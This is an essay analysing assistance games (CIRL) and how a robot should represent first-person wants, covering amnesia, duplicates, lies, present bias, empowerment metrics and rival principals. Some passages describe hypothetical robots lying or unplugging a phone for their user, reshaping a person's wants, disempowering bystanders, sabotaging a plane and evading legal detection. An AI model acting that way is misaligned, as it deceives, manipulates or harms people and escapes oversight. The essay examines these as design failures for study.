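If R assumes the person knows who he is, it concludes from his request that he is 90% likely to be generous, but the probability stays at 50% if R allows for his amnesia. Sending the dose to Ward 2 is worth 2 whether or not he is generous, while sending it to Ward 1 is worth 3 if he is generous and 0 if he isn't. Ward 1 is therefore better only if R is more than two-thirds sure that he is generous. An R that overlooks the amnesia sends the dose to the other patient, in Ward 1, and expects 2.7 from doing so, while an R that allows for it chooses Ward 2.

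CIRL builds in that mistake, because both players observe the state at every step. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, H also sees the state when he chooses his actions. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues point out that earlier analysis of assistance games assumed both players could see the state. In their games, each player receives observations that may leave the state uncertain. A designer can model the hospital as such a game by including which patient H is in the state and giving H observations that don't reveal it.

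R would usually do best to tell the patient that he is E. If he then asks for what he wants, R can expect a reward of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, compared with 2 for sending the dose to Ward 2 without telling him. R should tell him unless doing so lowers the reward by more than 0.5.

Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant that shares H's reward may do best to withhold information, in order to learn H's preferences, if H simply picks whatever gives the best immediate result. In the hospital example, a selfish patient who knows he is E asks for Ward 2 however bad he thinks D's surgery will be. While he is unsure who he is, his choice shows how he weighs the two pains against each other, which might be useful to R later. Emmons and colleagues also prove that this reason to withhold information disappears if H plays optimally or can communicate her preferences to the assistant. The patient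 can presumably do the latter, since he can ask for a painkiller and so could probably answer a question about pain.

Amnesia may affect a person's wants as well as their knowledge of facts. In both CIRL and the games of Emmons and colleagues, H observes θ, and neither definition allows for H forgetting it. Suppose Lingens gave up drinking ten years before his accident and now asks for whisky. R's old belief about his wants is a better guide than his request if he still wants to stay sober and has only forgotten that he does, but not if the accident changed his wants. With a fixed θ, R can only treat the request as a mistake.

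### A duplicate of H

Suppose H knows who she is when the game begins, and a machine makes an exact duplicate of her during the night. Two women wake up in identical rooms. Both remember asking the robot for coffee yesterday, and both think "I am H". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game with only one H, so their definition no longer describes this household. Nobody can duplicate a person, but H may also be a computer program, which is easy to copy.

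What R has learned about θ still applies after the woman is duplicated, because both women like coffee. A request from either is evidence about both, although R shouldn't count it twice. If someone who wants coffee asks for it nine times as often as someone who wants tea, two independent requests multiply the odds of coffee over tea by 81. Exact duplicates in identical rooms would make the same mistake, so two requests from them multiply the odds by only 9.

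Delivery is harder because there is only one cup. The designer can choose from several new labels, but none does everything the old one did.

| After the duplication, H is... | What R does with one cup | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The original woman | Brings it to her | The other gets nothing, and if H split down the middle, there is no original |
| Whoever gave the latest instruction | Brings it to the last to ask | Each has a reason to keep asking |
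| Both, with their rewards added | Brings it to either, or divides it | The reward is no longer what either wants for herself |
| Nobody | Stops | Two people who relied on the robot lose it |

If R serves only the original, it also has to identify her. The duplicate passes every test the original passes, even a fingerprint scan, so testing the women can't help R tell them apart. R needs a record of which bed each woman was in when the machine ran.

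If R adds the two women's rewards, it can choose a division that both approve of only while neither knows which of them is the original. Suppose half a cup of coffee is worth 0.7 to each woman and a full cup is worth 1. R splits the cup, for a total of 1.4. If the women knew that the cup would otherwise go to the original, but neither knew whether she was the original, both would approve of the split, since an even chance of a full cup is worth only 0.5. Once they found out, the original would prefer the full cup, even though the two women's first-person wants were identical all along. H could avoid some of this by choosing a rule before the machine runs, when there is still only one person to give the instruction.

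### Whether names are enough after all

Robert Stalnaker rejects the lesson Lewis draws from the gods. He holds that ignorance about who one is always involves ignorance about which world one lives in. Schwarz, in *Stalnaker on self-location*, works this out for two gods, A and B. A lives on the tallest mountain in world W and on the coldest in world V. He doesn't know whether the world is W or V, and if he learned that it was W, he would know where he was. Schwarz later corrected part of his description of Stalnaker's view in *Stalnaker on self-location II*. He still takes Stalnaker to deny that someone can know which world they live in and be unsure of their place in it.

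If Stalnaker is right, the two-line argument about D and E fails because it treats the two patients' possibilities as one world. For the asker there would be two worlds, one in which he is in Ward 1 and one in which he is in Ward 2, and a reward on worlds can be 0 in one and 1 in the other. A designer who wrote the hospital as a partially observable game would likewise make "H is D" and "H is E" separate states.

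Schwarz objects that, on this view, even someone with no information would know, supposing the world was a certain way, exactly where he was, which strikes him as "plain wrong". He also thinks Stalnaker's view makes action hard to explain, because two people who agree on every fact and want the same outcome may still have to act differently, as Al and Betty did with the bear.

An assistance game has an answer to this, since H and R share a reward but have separate policies. The game's definition ties each player to a place in the world, a link that Schwarz finds obscure in Stalnaker's theory. The definition does this even for the amnesiac, who acts as H whether or not he knows which bed is his.

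*Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* finds it plausible that the two gods case is impossible. It also shows that, under a simple rule for reading reports of knowledge in Stalnaker's models, "Lingens knows that I am hungry" can be true while "I am hungry" is false, because "I" refers to Lingens inside the report and to the speaker outside it. Repairs are available, but they have their own difficulties. The same shift in reference is likely when patients' wants are stored as sentences.

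In the case of the duplicates, Stalnaker's view gives us two worlds that differ only in which woman is H, but no way to tell them apart. Schwarz asks how a person could rule out a world just like ours in which two strangers had swapped identities. Stalnaker's answer, as Schwarz reports it, is that we rule it out simply by dealing with the actual person. A similar answer could work for a robot that kept H in view all night, but not for one that was switched off.

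Other philosophers deny that first-person attitudes need special treatment. Cappelen and Dever, who used a Superman example against Perry's supermarket story, treat Lingens's case as another puzzle about names, and so does Magidor. On a view that goes back to Gottlob Frege, "Lingens is in the library" and "I am in the library" are different propositions, so Lingens doesn't yet know every true proposition.

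Cappelen and Dever add that Lewis's properties explain little without a relation of "self-ascription", which he never explains. Wüstholz (2017), in *De Se Beliefs, Self-Ascription, and Primitiveness*, agrees that the account depends on this relation. On Lewis's account, the beliefs "Beta is happy" and "I am such that Beta is happy" have the same property as their content, though only one is about the believer. Wüstholz concludes that we must accept self-ascription as basic. Defenders of Lewis reply that it is less mysterious than it sounds. The words "it is raining" are neither true nor false until someone supplies a place and a time, and by default these are the speaker's. A property likewise needs an individual before it can be true or false, and by default this is the believer. CIRL also has a default, which the designer sets by writing H in the reward.

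The dispute matters less in the hospital case than its intensity suggests. All sides can agree that the patient in Ward 2 asked for the wrong thing because he didn't know who he was, and that R should tell him. They disagree about whether he was ignorant of his place in the world, of which world he was in, or of a proposition about himself. A designer can use any of these descriptions, provided the state can represent his ignorance and R knows whom it is serving.

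### Worlds without H

Nolan pointed out that, with centred worlds, u(w, i) has no value for a world without i, yet people care about worlds in which they don't exist. He much prefers a world in which his parents lived happily together without children to one in which kidnappers tortured them to death six months before he would have been conceived. Many people want the Axis to have lost the Second World War, even if they would then never have existed.

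Lewis would turn the wish about the war into the wish to live in a world where the Axis lost. He compared the saintly crusader, who on this view would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, to the snob, who would like to live in a better part of town. Nolan thinks the comparison gets the crusader wrong, because the crusader wants there to be no misery. Someone who only wanted to live in a world without it would have a different desire, which Nolan calls "cosmic squeamishness".

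A labelled reward assigns a number to each state, so it can cover states without H. But the designer has to write the numbers for those states directly, because setting i to H in u(w, i) gives values only for worlds that contain her.

Nolan's most extreme example is Sadsack, who wants above all never to have existed. Nolan distinguishes this from wanting to stop existing, which centred worlds can represent. A careless designer could confuse the two by having the state record only who is alive now. The reward for "Sadsack never existed" would then be 1 after his death, which gives R a reason to bring his death about. If the state records that he has lived, the reward is 0 whatever R does.

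A follower of Lewis could answer that none of this matters for choices, since people making a decision already know that they exist. This answer suits assistance games well, because a CIRL game needs an H to observe θ, so every state that R can reach has H in its past. Nolan concedes that Lewis's scheme is good enough for some purposes, but he thinks that wants about worlds without us still help to predict what we do. He imagines offering two people a way never to meet the poor. One wants there to be no poverty, and the other wants only not to live in a world with poverty. Nolan guesses that the second person is more likely to accept. Similarly, if a starving dog howls outside H's window, a robot would need to know whether she wants the dog not to starve or only wants not to hear it before choosing between feeding the dog and closing the shutters.

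Turner keeps Lewis's view that the contents of wants are properties, but changes the test for when a want is satisfied. Lewis's account naturally suggests that Sadsack's want not to exist is satisfied in a world if he has the property of non-existence there, and nothing can have that property. Turner asks instead whether the world, seen from outside, is as the want depicts it for Sadsack. Turner combines the open sentence "x does not exist" with Sadsack himself to get the proposition that Sadsack does not exist, which is true of every world without him. If someone denies that a property can yield such a proposition, Turner offers functions from individuals to propositions as the contents of wants instead.

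Turner replaces "I" with a name, as the designer does with H. But he uses the name only to check whether the want is satisfied and leaves the slot open in the want itself, so D and E can still want the same thing, with different results. In this notation, he extends u(w, i) to worlds that don't contain i, so one function covers both the hospital and Sadsack.

### When H can no longer act

H may also fall asleep, go into a coma or die. A CIRL game can continue, with doing nothing as H's only action. *AssistanceZero* uses the fact that once H's policy is fixed, R faces a single-agent problem with a hidden θ. This applies here because an H who always does nothing has a fixed policy. She would do nothing regardless of what she wanted, so R learns nothing more from her, as is also the case after her turn in the office-supplies game.

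Some of H's wants outlast her. After her death, the reward for "H has coffee" is 0 in every state, so R has no reason to make any. The reward for "H's daughter finishes school" still depends on whether she finishes, so R should go on paying the fees. H can no longer correct R's mistakes about θ, so they last as long as the wants that outlast her.

Temporary absence calls for a different policy from death. Suppose H is in a coma and R must either plant an orchard in her field or sell it. R believes there is a 0.6 probability that she wants the orchard. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so planting now is worth 0.6. If R waits a week, H wakes with probability p and tells it what she wants. With a weekly discount factor of 0.95, waiting is worth 0.95 × (p + 0.6 × (1 − p)), which is 0.76 when p is 0.5. Waiting is better whenever she has more than about an 8% chance of waking. If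 she has died, p is 0 and waiting is worth 0.57, which is less than planting now.

Even then, R may be able to learn more if it observes only part of the state. In CIRL, R observes the whole state, so it can't get any more evidence after H's last action. In a partially observable game, a letter about the field could be lying in a drawer. If R thinks there is a 20% chance that such a letter exists, and believes it would settle the matter, searching is worth 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so R should search if doing so lowers the reward by less than that. But someone else could have written the letter, and H can no longer deny writing it.

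## Wants about one's own acts and about the present moment

Some wants are about who does something, so nobody else can satisfy them on the person's behalf. Suppose H is at the foot of a mountain and tells R, "I want to climb it myself." The designer writes a reward that depends only on the state and equals 1 when H reaches the summit and 0 before that. The climb takes ten hours, and a flight in R's helicopter takes one. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, the climb is worth about 0.35 and the flight 0.9, so R flies her up.

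Thomas Nagel discusses a want like this in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argues that if someone has a bad headache, everyone has a reason to want it to stop. But if someone badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, other people have little reason to care whether he gets to the top. R does have a reason to care about H's climb, because it receives her reward, but the state-only reward depends only on where she ends up.

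The CIRL reward also depends on both players' actions in the present step, so it can give 1 if H walks onto the summit and 0 if R sets her down there. But it doesn't depend directly on earlier actions. If the route has ten stages, R could carry H through nine of them and let her walk the last, and both would get the full reward. The designer could instead give 0.1 for each stage that H walks. If R carries her for half the route, they then get 0.5, which is wrong if H thinks that a climb with any lift doesn't count. To make the reward all or nothing, the state has to record whether R has carried her at any earlier stage.

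Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, make the same point about goals such as "never enter the room". These goals constrain a whole path, but a set of states can represent them if each state records the history that led to it. In their model, a history includes states but not actions, so if the state contained only H's position, R carrying her up the footpath at walking pace would produce the same history as her climbing it.

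The designer also has to decide how much help is too much. H may welcome a weather report and a rope but object to a push. One test in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which evaluates how well AI assistants support people's agency, gives the assistant a question, typically from a student, and a request for guidance without the answer. An assistant scores highly if it gives her background and support but leaves the answer to her. Here the student has stated how much help she wants, whereas *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that sets the limit without asking. It writes the longest continuation of a person's text whose cumulative likelihood, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 and the threshold is 0.6, the assistant writes three words and stops. This leaves the unpredictable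 design decisions to a programmer. But a student practising on a standard exercise may want to write the most predictable lines herself.

### Two lies on the telephone

H also wants not to lie. The designer replaces "I" with H as usual and subtracts 10 from the reward for each lie H tells. Suppose a colleague is about to call H about a late report. R predicts that H will panic and tell two lies, although she would rather not. R could answer the phone and tell the colleague one lie, that H is out, or it could unplug the phone. Let k be the penalty for each lie R tells.

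| What R does | Lies by H | Lies by R | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out of it | 2 | 0 | −20 |
| Answers and tells one lie | 0 | 1 | −k |
| Unplugs the phone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer thought only about H's lies, k is 0. Lying scores higher than staying out of it whenever k is less than 20. Unplugging the phone also scores higher if H minds the unplugging by less than 20.

This misreads H, who wanted to be honest. She didn't ask R to reduce the number of lies she told by whatever means were easiest. A friend who shared her concern would be unlikely to lie for her, and would probably leave her to answer her own phone.

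Philosophers call a want or reason *agent-relative* if it gives its holder a special place. The want "that I not lie" is agent-relative, while "that there be fewer lies" is not. Derek Parfit applies the distinction to moral theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different people different aims. By this definition, an assistance game is agent-neutral between H and R because both receive the same reward.

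Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) explains why it is puzzling for a rule to forbid lying even when one lie would prevent more lies. He imagines a case in which five people will break such a rule unless one other person breaks it in an equally bad way. If breaking the rule is so objectionable, it seems odd to forbid the act that would leave the fewest violations. Scheffler could find no satisfactory rationale for such restrictions, although he defended people's freedom to give their own projects extra weight. Nagel accepts the restrictions and argues that someone who intends harm, even as a means to a good end, lets the harm guide their action. Anyone who sides with Scheffler may think R should take the call. But if H accepts the restriction, a robot that serves her has to represent it whether or not philosophers can justify it.

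The coffee robot went wrong because it copied H's first-person want, but copying works better for the want "that I not lie." A robot that adopts this want, with "I" referring to itself, won't lie to the colleague. H would want that of the robot, although the copied want doesn't make it care whether H lies.

### The missing penalty

A designer can get a similar effect in the shared reward by setting k above 20, but the right k is hard to find. Suppose R has seen H turn down a benefit worth 8 to avoid telling a lie, and has seen her lie for a benefit worth 12. These choices show that she values one of her own lies at about −10. She would be just as likely to make them if k were 0 or 1,000, because she never acts as R, so R's belief about k doesn't change from its prior. H could reveal k by how she treats R, for instance by scolding it after a lie or telling it never to lie for her. But how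 much R's lies matter to her is a new question for her, and she may not have an answer.

No finite k makes the rule a real restriction either. If k is 50, R doesn't intervene when H is about to tell two lies, but it lies when she is about to tell six, because six carry a penalty of 60. Raising k only raises the number of H's lies at which R lies.

Moral philosophers have long disputed whether a ranking of outcomes can represent restrictions of this sort. James Dreier argues in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) that it can, if each person has their own ranking. H's ranking puts outcomes in which H lies near the bottom, and Ben's does the same for outcomes in which Ben lies. If each person does what is best by their own ranking, nobody lies to prevent someone else's lies. Douglas Portmore develops the idea in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), where each person's ranking reflects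 which outcomes that person has most reason to prefer.

Mark Schroeder objects in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and "Good"* (2007) that the approach needs a relation of being better relative to a person, which has no ordinary expression. The nearest phrase, "good for H", means something else, since keeping a promise can be bad for H even when it is better relative to H. He argues that always doing what is best is an appealing idea because it concerns what is good, and that this appeal doesn't carry over to an invented relation.

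Dreier's rankings give a designer a function to maximise. In the notation for first-person wants, this is u(w, i) with i left open. Schroeder's objection still matters when interpreting "for" in the robot's objective of maximising reward *for* the human. If a designer takes "for" to mean what is good for H, R may encourage a profitable lie that H would refuse to tell.

The larger obstacle is that Dreier's method needs a separate ranking of outcomes for each player, but the game has only one. If H must not lie even to prevent someone else's lie, she has to rank an outcome in which only R tells a lie above one in which only H does. If the same restriction applies to R, it needs the reverse ranking. A shared reward gives each outcome a single number, so at most one player can have the ranking it needs. Making k very large gives R the right ranking but implies that H should tell many lies to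 prevent one of R's, so R would misread her when she refused. The designer could leave the restriction out of the reward and delete lying from R's list of actions, but R could still unplug the phone.

### Preferences with gaps and priorities

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) changes the form of the preferences instead. It models an assistance game in which the human sends the robot a set of choices, and the robot learns her utility from them and then acts, does nothing or defers to her.

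Benavoli and colleagues first drop the assumption that preferences are *complete*, meaning that a person can always say which of two options is better or that they are equally good. People who train language models often show someone two answers and make them pick one. If the person finds the answers incomparable, she may pick differently next time, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that R will then model her as an imperfectly rational chooser. They instead give her several utilities. In one example, an option scores 9.1 and 8.88 on two utilities and another scores 9.47 and 3.05. Neither option scores higher on both utilities, so she keeps both options. She rejects an option that scores 7.25 and 1.79, because the 9.47 option scores higher on both utilities.

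This suits H if she has no settled view about R's lies. Suppose k is 0 on one of her utilities and 25 on the other, and R can only lie or stay out of it. Lying is better on the first utility and staying out is better on the second, so neither option is ruled out, and R needs a further rule, such as asking her. If R instead treated the two values as equally likely guesses, it would average them to 12.5 and lie. Averaging is reasonable if H has a definite k that R doesn't know, but not if she has none.

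Benavoli and colleagues also drop the *Archimedean* property, by which enough small amounts always add up to more than a large one. They use *lexicographic* utilities, which compare options on one measure first and use the next only to break ties. Their example is a shutdown instruction, which takes priority over whatever task R is doing. In the telephone example, a designer could rank outcomes first by how few lies R tells and use everything else only to break ties. R would then not lie to prevent six of H's lies or any larger number.

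Lexicographic utilities make the choice of label more important. If the designer ranks outcomes first by how few lies *H* tells, R will do anything to prevent one, including locking her in a room. If R's own lies come first, it won't lie even to a burglar who asks where H is hiding, whereas many philosophers who accept restrictions on lying allow exceptions when enough is at stake. Another problem remains whatever the penalty for lying. If R expects to tell two lies tomorrow unless it tells one today, the ranking favours lying today. But a person who won't lie doesn't lie today in order to lie less overall, because her want "that I not lie" is about what she does now, as well as about her.

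### What happens to "now"

A centred world can mark a time as well as an individual, so the utility function becomes u(w, i, t). A designer who replaces "I" with H must still decide how to handle t. If H says "I want coffee now" at 9:00, the natural choice is to set t to 9:00 and allow a few minutes' delay. R then gets no reward for coffee that arrives at 9:40. If the designer leaves t open, R uses the time at which it acts. At 9:40 it gets reward if H has coffee at 9:40, so it keeps bringing cups all morning. This is the same error as copying the "I", with the robot's "now" in place of H's.

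Filling in a clock time works for a request, because H makes it at a particular moment. But she holds the rule against lying at every moment, so the designer would have to write "no lie at 9:00", "no lie at 9:01" and so on. A reward that adds these up becomes a reward for telling as few lies as possible, which allows one lie today if it prevents two tomorrow. To avoid this, some defenders of the ranking approach index rankings to times as well as to people. A player in an assistance game would then need a new ranking at each step, but the reward function stays the same throughout the game.

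Ordinary impatience causes the same trouble. Suppose H has a cake. Eating it on day 1 is worth 10 to her, and serving it to friends on day 2 is worth 15. Like many people, H gives extra weight to the present, which economists call *present bias*. With a bias of 0.5, she halves the value of anything that happens after today.

| When H is choosing | Eat the cake on day 1 | Serve it on day 2 | What she prefers |
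|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 5 | 7.5 | Serve it |
| Day 1 | 10 | 7.5 | Eat it |

H changes her mind overnight without learning anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call θ a "static" parameter and give the game one discount factor, γ, and no choice of θ and γ can produce this change. On day 0, each plan's value is the reward for day 0 plus γ times the plan's value on day 1. The reward for day 0 is the same under both plans, and multiplying by γ doesn't alter their order, so whichever plan is better on day 0 is still better on day 1. With these numbers, H should plan on both days to serve the cake if γ is above 2/3 and to eat it if γ is below 2/3.

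Suppose people act on their preference 90% of the time, and H says on day 0 that she will serve the cake but eats it on day 1. If R considers only a patient H and an impatient H, its belief doesn't change however often she does this, because each type would do it with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If R also considers a present-biased H, who would do it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, then from equal priors R becomes about 82% sure after one observation that H is present-biased.

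In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman infer what a person values together with the person's bias and false beliefs. In one of their examples, someone sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A model that ignores bias concludes that the person prefers doughnuts, while theirs can conclude that the person prefers the café and gave in to temptation. Their model also distinguishes a *naive* person, who doesn't foresee the temptation, from a *sophisticated* one, who takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Human volunteers given the same observations also allowed for such lapses when judging what someone valued.

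### Which H?

Even with an exact model of H's biases, R can't determine what to do with the cake on day 1. R should hide it if what H wanted on day 0 counts, and fetch a fork if what she wants on day 1 counts. The label H refers to the same woman on both days, so it doesn't settle which day's wants R should follow.

R could treat the bias as an error and use the undiscounted values. Serving the cake is then worth 15 against 10, and R follows H's day 0 preference. This seems right for cake, but not for every preference reversal with the same arithmetic. Suppose H resolves on Monday to get through Tuesday's dental surgery without painkillers, and on Tuesday she asks for one. Few people would want R to hold her to Monday's plan. The formula for present bias fits both cases, so R can't use it to decide whether to follow H's earlier or later preference.

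H can settle some cases herself. If she is sophisticated, meaning that she foresees her craving, she may ask R on day 0 to lock the cake in a box until day 2, much as people put savings where they can't easily spend them. Her instruction then conflicts with her craving on day 1, but it is better evidence than R's own theory of her bias. She may still ask for the key on day 1, so R needs a rule for which request prevails.

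People's wants also change permanently, and R may be able to cause the change. Suppose H wants to learn the violin, and with R's help she has a 30% chance of succeeding. R could instead talk her into wanting to watch television, a want it can always satisfy. If the reward depends on what H wants at the end, teaching her yields an expected reward of 0.3 and talking her out of it yields 1. If the reward depends on what she wants at the start, R won't try to change her mind, but it will also keep her at the violin after she has sincerely lost interest.

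*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by extending the standard decision model so that a person's reward function can change in response to what the AI does. It compares eight ways of defining what the AI should maximise, and finds that each either gives the AI a reason to influence people in ways they may not want or makes it too cautious to be useful. The trade-off in the violin example therefore probably doesn't come from careless design.

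### Enlarging what people can do

If a designer can't say which of H's wants to serve, R might instead help H attain whatever she turns out to want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a robot that tries to increase the number of goals people could reach. It has a model of how people act when they pursue each of many possible goals, but never forms a belief about anyone's actual goals.

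In their measure, a goal is a set of states, such as "H is in the garden". For each possible goal, R estimates the probability p that H would attain it if she tried. H's power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squares of these probabilities. If she can choose between two goals and is sure to attain whichever she picks, her power is log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, there are four goals with probability 0.5, and her power is log2(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Squaring makes reliable options count for more. A later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives the logarithmic form from axioms, for example that adding a goal nobody can reach leaves power unchanged. The axioms require the exponent on p to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham prefer 2.

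An older measure, *empowerment*, is how much a person's actions can influence future states, regardless of what she wants. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot can connect H's controls either to seven switches that are irrelevant to her four possible goals or to the goals themselves. With the switches, H can flip one or do nothing at each of three steps, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Control over the goals gives only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore give H the switches and leave her unable to attain any goal.

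Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 objective in a small simulated grid with one human behind a locked door. The human's goal was to reach a particular square, but R didn't know this. In all five training runs, R learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce help without goal inference, at least in a tiny world with one person, where nearly anything the human might want lay beyond the door. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves tests to a companion paper.

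The approach can help H on day 0. Suppose that if she set out to serve the cake on day 2, she would have an 80% chance of giving in and eating it on day 1. Her power is then log2(1 + 0.04), or about 0.06 bits. If R gives her a box with a time lock, she can be sure of either outcome, and her power rises to 1 bit. So R should offer the box and let her decide whether to use it. But the 80% counts eating the cake on day 1 as failing at a goal she still has. If her goal changes overnight, eating the cake achieves her new goal, and the box prevents it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume the goal stays fixed within each stretch of interaction, and a designer who does the same has to choose how long a stretch lasts.

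The approach works less well for the climber. Suppose H can stay at the base, try to reach the summit on foot with a 0.6 probability of success, or ride to the top if there is a cable car.

| What R provides | Stay at the base | Summit on foot | Summit by cable car | H's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The footpath only | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.44 bits |
| The cable car only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Both | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.24 bits |

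R will build the cable car beside the path if it can. If there is room for only one, it will replace the path, because the measure treats all goals alike and riding is more reliable than climbing. It will do this even if H has told it that she wants to climb.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which R learns about H's actual goals and weights each goal in the sum by how likely R thinks it is. If R is 90% sure that H wants to climb and gives each other goal a 5% probability, the weighted sum is about 0.37 for the path and 0.10 for the cable car, so R keeps the path. But R has to learn what H wants from her words and acts, which brings back the difficulties of an assistance game.

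Even without any beliefs about goals, R needs to know whose power to count. "That I have many options" is a first-person want, and a robot that copied it would collect options for itself. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by having R count the power of a set of humans chosen by the designer. For each person in the set, R divides 1 by the sum of the squared probabilities of that person's options. It then adds up the results and tries to keep the total low. This reward treats everyone in the set impartially and ignores everyone else. Suppose Ana and Ben have two sure options each, so the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If R took one of Ben's options and gave Ana a million, the total would rise to slightly over 1, so R leaves Ben's options alone. But if the set contains only Ana, the same act lowers the total from 1/2 to about a millionth, so R takes Ben's option.

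Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment in small grids that also contained a bystander. In 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than they would have had beside an assistant that moved at random. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for the corner.

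The definition counts even the smallest decrease, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander might score about 50%. The percentages alone are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm, and the observed behaviour is more informative. An assistant that inferred the user's goal did worse in every condition. When it could also freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, the bystander lost empowerment in 96% of layouts.

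Yang and colleagues then added the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Among 106 layouts in which the bystander had lost out, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. They weighted the two people equally and note that there is no agreed way to choose the weights.

Heitzig and Potham expect that in very large settings it will also be hard to tell who counts as human. A patient in a coma has almost no power by their measure, so R would act differently toward everyone else in the ward if it left her out of the set of humans or wrongly included a program that imitates her.

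## Several people who each put themselves first

When a robot takes several people's wants into account, those wants can conflict even if they are the same. Suppose Ana and Ben reach a checkout together and each thinks "I want to be first." The same function u(w, i) describes both wants, and it equals 1 if i is first in w and 0 if not. But substituting their names for i gives two different rewards, u(w, Ana) and u(w, Ben).

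| | Ana is first | Ben is first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward labelled Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Reward labelled Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

The labelled rewards are opposed and their sum never changes, so a robot that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer either order. If Ana wanted coffee and Ben wanted tea instead, the robot could bring both. *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, who helped to devise CIRL, describes the extreme case, in which everyone wants to be the all-powerful ruler of the universe and most people will be disappointed.

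The robot is indifferent only between Ana and Ben. If Carla, whom it doesn't serve, is at the front, the sum is 0, and the robot gains 1 by putting either of them ahead of her. The robot also stops being indifferent if Ana has a train to catch and being first is worth 3 to her, because the sum is then 3 when she is first and 1 when Ben is. It now has to know how much each cares about being first, and both have a reason to exaggerate.

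### Wealth measured against a neighbour's

Some people want more for themselves and also want more than their neighbour has. Suppose Ana's reward is her own wealth minus 0.8 times Ben's, and Ben's is his own wealth minus 0.8 times hers. Each has a robot that can spend 5 of its owner's wealth to destroy 10 of the other person's. The table shows how the rewards change.

| What happens | Ana's wealth | Ben's wealth | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Sum of rewards |
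|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ana's robot destroys | −5 | −10 | +3 | −6 | −3 |
| Only Ben's robot destroys | −10 | −5 | −6 | +3 | −3 |
| Both destroy | −15 | −15 | −3 | −3 | −6 |

A robot loyal to Ana gains 3 by destroying Ben's wealth, whatever Ben's robot does. Ben's robot likewise gains 3 by destroying Ana's wealth, so both robots do it, and Ana and Ben each end up worse off by their own standards than if neither robot had acted.

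A robot maximizing the sum of the two rewards wouldn't do this. The sum is 0.2 times total wealth, so it doesn't depend on who owns what, and it falls by 3 if either person's wealth is destroyed this way. But the robot also has little reason to create wealth. An extra 10 for Ana adds only 2 to the sum, so the robot wouldn't produce it if the work lowered the sum by 3. If each person's reward subtracted 1.2 times the other's wealth instead of 0.8 times, the sum would be −0.2 times total wealth, and the robot would do best to impoverish them both.

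A shared reward makes each robot exactly as partial as its principal, so neither robot has any envy of its own. Ana's robot has correctly learned the labelled reward that an assistance game prescribes. If that reward were her own wealth plus 0.8 times Ben's, the same robot would gain 3 by spending 5 of her wealth to give Ben 10.

People do have wants like these. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic experiments, such as money-burning games, that study how willing people are to harm others at a cost to themselves. *Human Compatible* retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer told Sachs he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. A robot designer therefore has to decide how to handle such wants.

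### Loyalty within limits

The simplest policy is for each robot to serve its owner and ignore everyone else. In *Human Compatible*, Harriet finds that her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general, so her robot, Robbie, arranges a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane. If Harriet cares about other people, Robbie won't do this, because her reward includes their welfare. If she doesn't, he will also push ahead of others at the checkout and walk past a stranger having a heart attack so that her ice cream doesn't melt.

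Laws could restrain robots, for instance through strict liability, which makes owners pay for whatever their robots do. Suppose the state fines Ana 20 if it discovers that her robot destroyed Ben's wealth. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected fine is 2 and the robot still gains 1. If the chance is 20%, the robot loses 1 by destroying the wealth, but it can still gain if it first finds a way to make discovery less likely. *Human Compatible* raises this objection and adds that robots would find so many loopholes that legislators would be writing new laws every day. People exploit fewer loopholes, partly because they understand the principles behind the laws and partly because they aren't ingenious enough.

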